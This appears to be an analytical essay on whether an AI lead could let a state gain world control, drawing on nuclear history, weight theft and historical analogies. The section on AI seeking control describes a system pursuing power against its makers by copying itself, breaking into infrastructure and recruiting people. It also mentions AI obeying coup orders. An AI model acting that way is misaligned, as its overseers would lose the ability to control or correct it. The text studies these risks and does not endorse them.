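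Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two advantages that AI might give a state. With "subnuclear dominance" it could subdue opponents while leaving their nuclear weapons intact, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their power and communications. With a "strategic monopoly" it could also prevent nuclear retaliation, leaving its rivals at its mercy. They suggest that AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or improve missile defence enough to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. Aschenbrenner expects much the same.

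Such an attack would have to be almost perfect. Russia deploys roughly 1,700 long-range warheads. If an attack destroyed 99% of them, 17 would remain, and a defence that stopped 90% of those would still let one or two through. The surviving warheads would probably be clustered, since one overlooked submarine can carry dozens. The leader could not rehearse the attack on the real target, so it would have to trust its own estimate of how well the attack would work.

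Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out two conditions for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage:

1. Military capability must leap forward very quickly. If it improved gradually, other states would have time to build similar systems or to interfere.
2. The new capability must undermine existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think a leader would need a large and rapid gain to overcome nuclear deterrence. They accept that AI could threaten a rival's ability to retaliate, by finding its weapons or by attacking the systems that control them. But they regard this mainly as a danger rather than a way to gain control. A government that merely suspected its weapons were vulnerable might put them on higher alert, which would make an accidental war more likely.

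The critics and the advocates therefore agree about much of what AI might eventually do, but disagree about whether one state could do it before the others reacted. Tracking every submarine would require sensors across whole oceans, and a missile defence would require large numbers of interceptors. These systems would take a long time to build, and rivals would probably notice. A state with a seven-month lead would have to design, build and deploy all this in less than a year, unless its lead grew a great deal. A cyberattack on the systems that transmit launch orders would need fewer factories and might be quicker, but the attacker could not be sure it had worked until the other side tried to fire.

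Rivals might also act before the leader was ready. Under what Hendrycks and his co-authors call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any state that sought AI dominance could expect sabotage, from hidden interference with training to missile strikes on data centres. Katzke and Futerman think a state could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, could not see how close the project was to achieving it, or believed they were likely to win the race themselves. They cite a war game in which players who had fallen behind regularly turned to military force.

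The historical evidence for this threat of sabotage is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack. An attack under MAIM would be much riskier, because the attacker would be the weaker side and its target would have nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, precisely targeted damage, even in wars between capable states. Sabotage might delay a leader, but a rival could not rely on it to do so.

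If AI did overcome nuclear deterrence, the leader would only be in the same position as leaders before 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon. It would still have to defeat and govern large states, which earlier leaders seldom managed against a peer rival.

### Will the technology leak?

China took about 20 years to build its stealth fighter, even with stolen American designs. A stolen AI model would be far more useful than those designs were, because its weights are a file and a copy works as well as the original. The thief would need skilled people to improve the model, but could run it almost immediately.

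AI companies could not stop a determined state from taking their models' weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five levels of security, and only the highest would protect a company against the best-resourced states. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and that no quick fix would get them to level four or five.

If China stole the best American AI model, it would have a model of the same quality but would get much less total work from it, because it has fewer chips to run it on. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. At that ratio, China could run only about a sixteenth as many copies of the model as the United States could. Segal's figures for May 2025 imply a smaller ratio of 5 to 1, with 75% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in the United States and 15%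 in China.

Methods spread even when nobody steals the weights. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how Chinese companies save effort by following American ones. They can train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation), adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, read published research, and pick up ideas from spies or at parties in San Francisco. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind, rather than six or seven.

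Holloway similarly estimated that the Soviet bomb would have taken six or seven years without spies, rather than four. The two estimates measure slightly different things, but both suggest that perfect secrecy would lengthen the leader's lead by a factor of only about one and a half to two. For the United States today, that would mean a lead of little more than a year.

American companies and officials are trying to reduce the leaks. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States has tightened the rules on renting chips in Asia to Chinese companies and that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation. The site estimates that China's lag could grow to nine months. ChinaTalk says that if American companies delayed each model's release by another six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of models to learn from. The gap between the models each side had, including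 unreleased ones, might then stay the same or widen.

An AI company that withheld its models from outsiders would give up sales, as Britain's machine-builders had to under the export bans. A government with an atomic bomb had no customers for it, whereas AI companies make money by selling access. A rival can also do serious harm with a model that is well behind the frontier. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. A state that only wants to deter an attack may not need to catch up.

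Kokotajlo expected secrets to be safer once AI systems did the research. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises Toby Ord's argument that even security as tight as at Los Alamos would let key ideas out and leave rival teams close behind. Katzke and Futerman add that strict security might drive away the best researchers. It would probably also concentrate the whole project in a few places, making it easier for a rival to destroy.

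Copying currently makes a lasting lead less likely in AI than in stealth aircraft. This could change if companies kept their best systems secret and protected them far better than they do now.

### What if the AI itself seeks control?

Unlike a musket, an AI system that can act by itself might pursue goals its makers never intended and seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that it becomes more likely if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage. The system would then have improved very quickly, perhaps too quickly for researchers to develop ways of controlling it, and it would be stronger than any army that might try to stop it.

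A leader is less likely to control the world than to build an AI system that could, because it may lose control of the system. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that some project builds a system capable of taking over the world, and a 50% chance that its owners lose control of the system if they build it. The owners then have a 10% chance of holding that power, and the system has a 10% chance of holding it. A large, sudden lead might therefore do less for a government than advocates of such a lead expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the same point about an "intelligence explosion", in which each AI system quickly builds a better one.

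The closest precedent for an AI system acting against its makers is Cortés, who defied his own governor and relied on a captured emperor and local allies. Like Cortés, such a system would begin with few resources and would probably need people to work for it, at least at first. Comparisons with rivalries between states fit less well because they assume that each state controls its own weapons.

The AI system would have some advantages that Cortés lacked. It could copy itself, and it might break into the computers that modern governments, banks and power companies rely on. But it would depend on data centres and electricity that people control, and its makers can study it before they deploy it, whereas the Aztecs had no chance to study cavalry. De Soto's failure is also a reason not to assume that such an attempt would succeed.

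An independent AI system would also weaken two of the protections described above. A rival that steals a model normally reduces the leader's advantage. But if the model wanted power, the theft would put more copies of it in more places. Nuclear weapons deter a government because it has cities to lose. An AI system might not care about any city, and the data centres it ran on could be in the country that wanted to strike back.

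AI systems might act for themselves, which lowers the chance that a state will control the world through AI and raises the chance that something other than a state will. The size of these effects is very uncertain because no past technology could act for itself.

### Could a leader rule with fewer people?

In the past, leading states often won wars but then lacked the people to hold what they had taken, or depended on local soldiers who might rebel, as Britain did in India. AI could ease both problems. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect large numbers of AI agents to do the work of a skilled workforce, so a state could turn money into labour. They also warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian government unshakable. Lyall and Wilson attributed the failures of mechanised armies to how little their soldiers learned from the villages they drove past. Cameras, phones and AI systems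 to search the recordings might give an occupier far more information than foot soldiers had. If so, control would last longer than it did in most past cases, where it rarely lasted fifty years.

A government with excellent AI software but few robots would still need soldiers and police to enforce its orders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that robotics has advanced comparatively slowly, and they doubt that AI will soon let a state build weapons fast enough to dominate others.

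The same change could let a small group take over its own country. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, which would make a coup much more likely to succeed. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but an AI system might obey one unless its makers had trained it to put constitutional rules above its operators' instructions. Segal similarly worries that AI companies could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power if they built superintelligence.

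Governments still have considerable power over AI companies. In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Segal, the American military was using Anthropic's model in its operations in Iran at the time, so the government also depended on the company.

### What can an analogy show?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear technology. The works mostly agree that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do enormous harm. They also agree on many of the differences: software is harder to detect than uranium, private companies lead in AI, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has convinced governments of AI's danger.

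Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite these differences. Researchers can borrow concepts from it, such as the idea of deterrence that Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted. They can also learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. And because the comparison shows that governments once took very radical proposals seriously, it makes it easier to propose something equally radical for AI.

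That is a reasonable defence of nuclear history as a source of ideas, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to fault, because Hatz also counts the discovery that a nuclear policy would fail for AI as a useful lesson. Her review covered only works that make recommendations based on nuclear history, so it cannot show how often the comparison has misled people. None of the three uses indicates how likely a leader in AI is to gain control.

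Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, is more critical of comparing AI to nuclear weapons. She observes that writers have compared AI to more than fifty things, with nuclear weapons now the dominant comparison. She thinks it helps by drawing attention to how much power one person can hold. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly consequential decision to release a model. But a nuclear launch kills people directly, while a released model does harm later, when some users misuse it. She quotes two experts who argue that nuclear history has no equivalent to releasing such a powerful technology to the public.

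Talk of a new Manhattan Project can also mislead people about what the original achieved. Katzke and Futerman write that the case for racing depends on superintelligence being, like nuclear weapons, a single development that changes the balance of power immediately and dramatically. The atomic bomb did not quite do that, because the United States needed years to build a large arsenal. If superintelligence resembled the bomb in this respect, its owner would also need time to turn it into usable power.

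Much of the disagreement about analogies comes from using them for two different purposes. One is to estimate a probability, which requires many past cases that resemble the new one in whatever determined their outcomes. There has been only one nuclear monopoly, and we can't observe how it would have gone with a more aggressive president or without Soviet spies. Adding the conquistadors and the British Empire gives more cases, but AI differs from them in the ways described above, some of which make decisive control more likely and others less likely. The rates computed earlier are therefore a rough starting point at best.

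Past cases can also help identify the process that produced a result and the conditions it needed. Klaus Fuchs shortened the American nuclear monopoly because he had access to the bomb's design and wanted to help the Soviet Union, and because Soviet engineers could build what he described. One can check whether each condition holds for AI, even though a language model is very different from a plutonium bomb. Many employees have access to valuable secrets today, but fewer might if AI systems did the research. China has engineers who could use a stolen model, but not enough chips to use it as widely as its owner could.

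A single well-documented case can show that a mechanism exists but not how often it operates, and a writer can find a case to support almost any conclusion. Someone debating whether AI will take over can cite Cortés as evidence that it will or de Soto as evidence that it won't. A fairer method is to list the conditions that differed between the two expeditions and ask which of them an AI system would meet. Estimating the strength of each mechanism requires evidence about AI itself, such as measurements of how quickly trailing developers catch up and tests of whether companies can protect their model weights.
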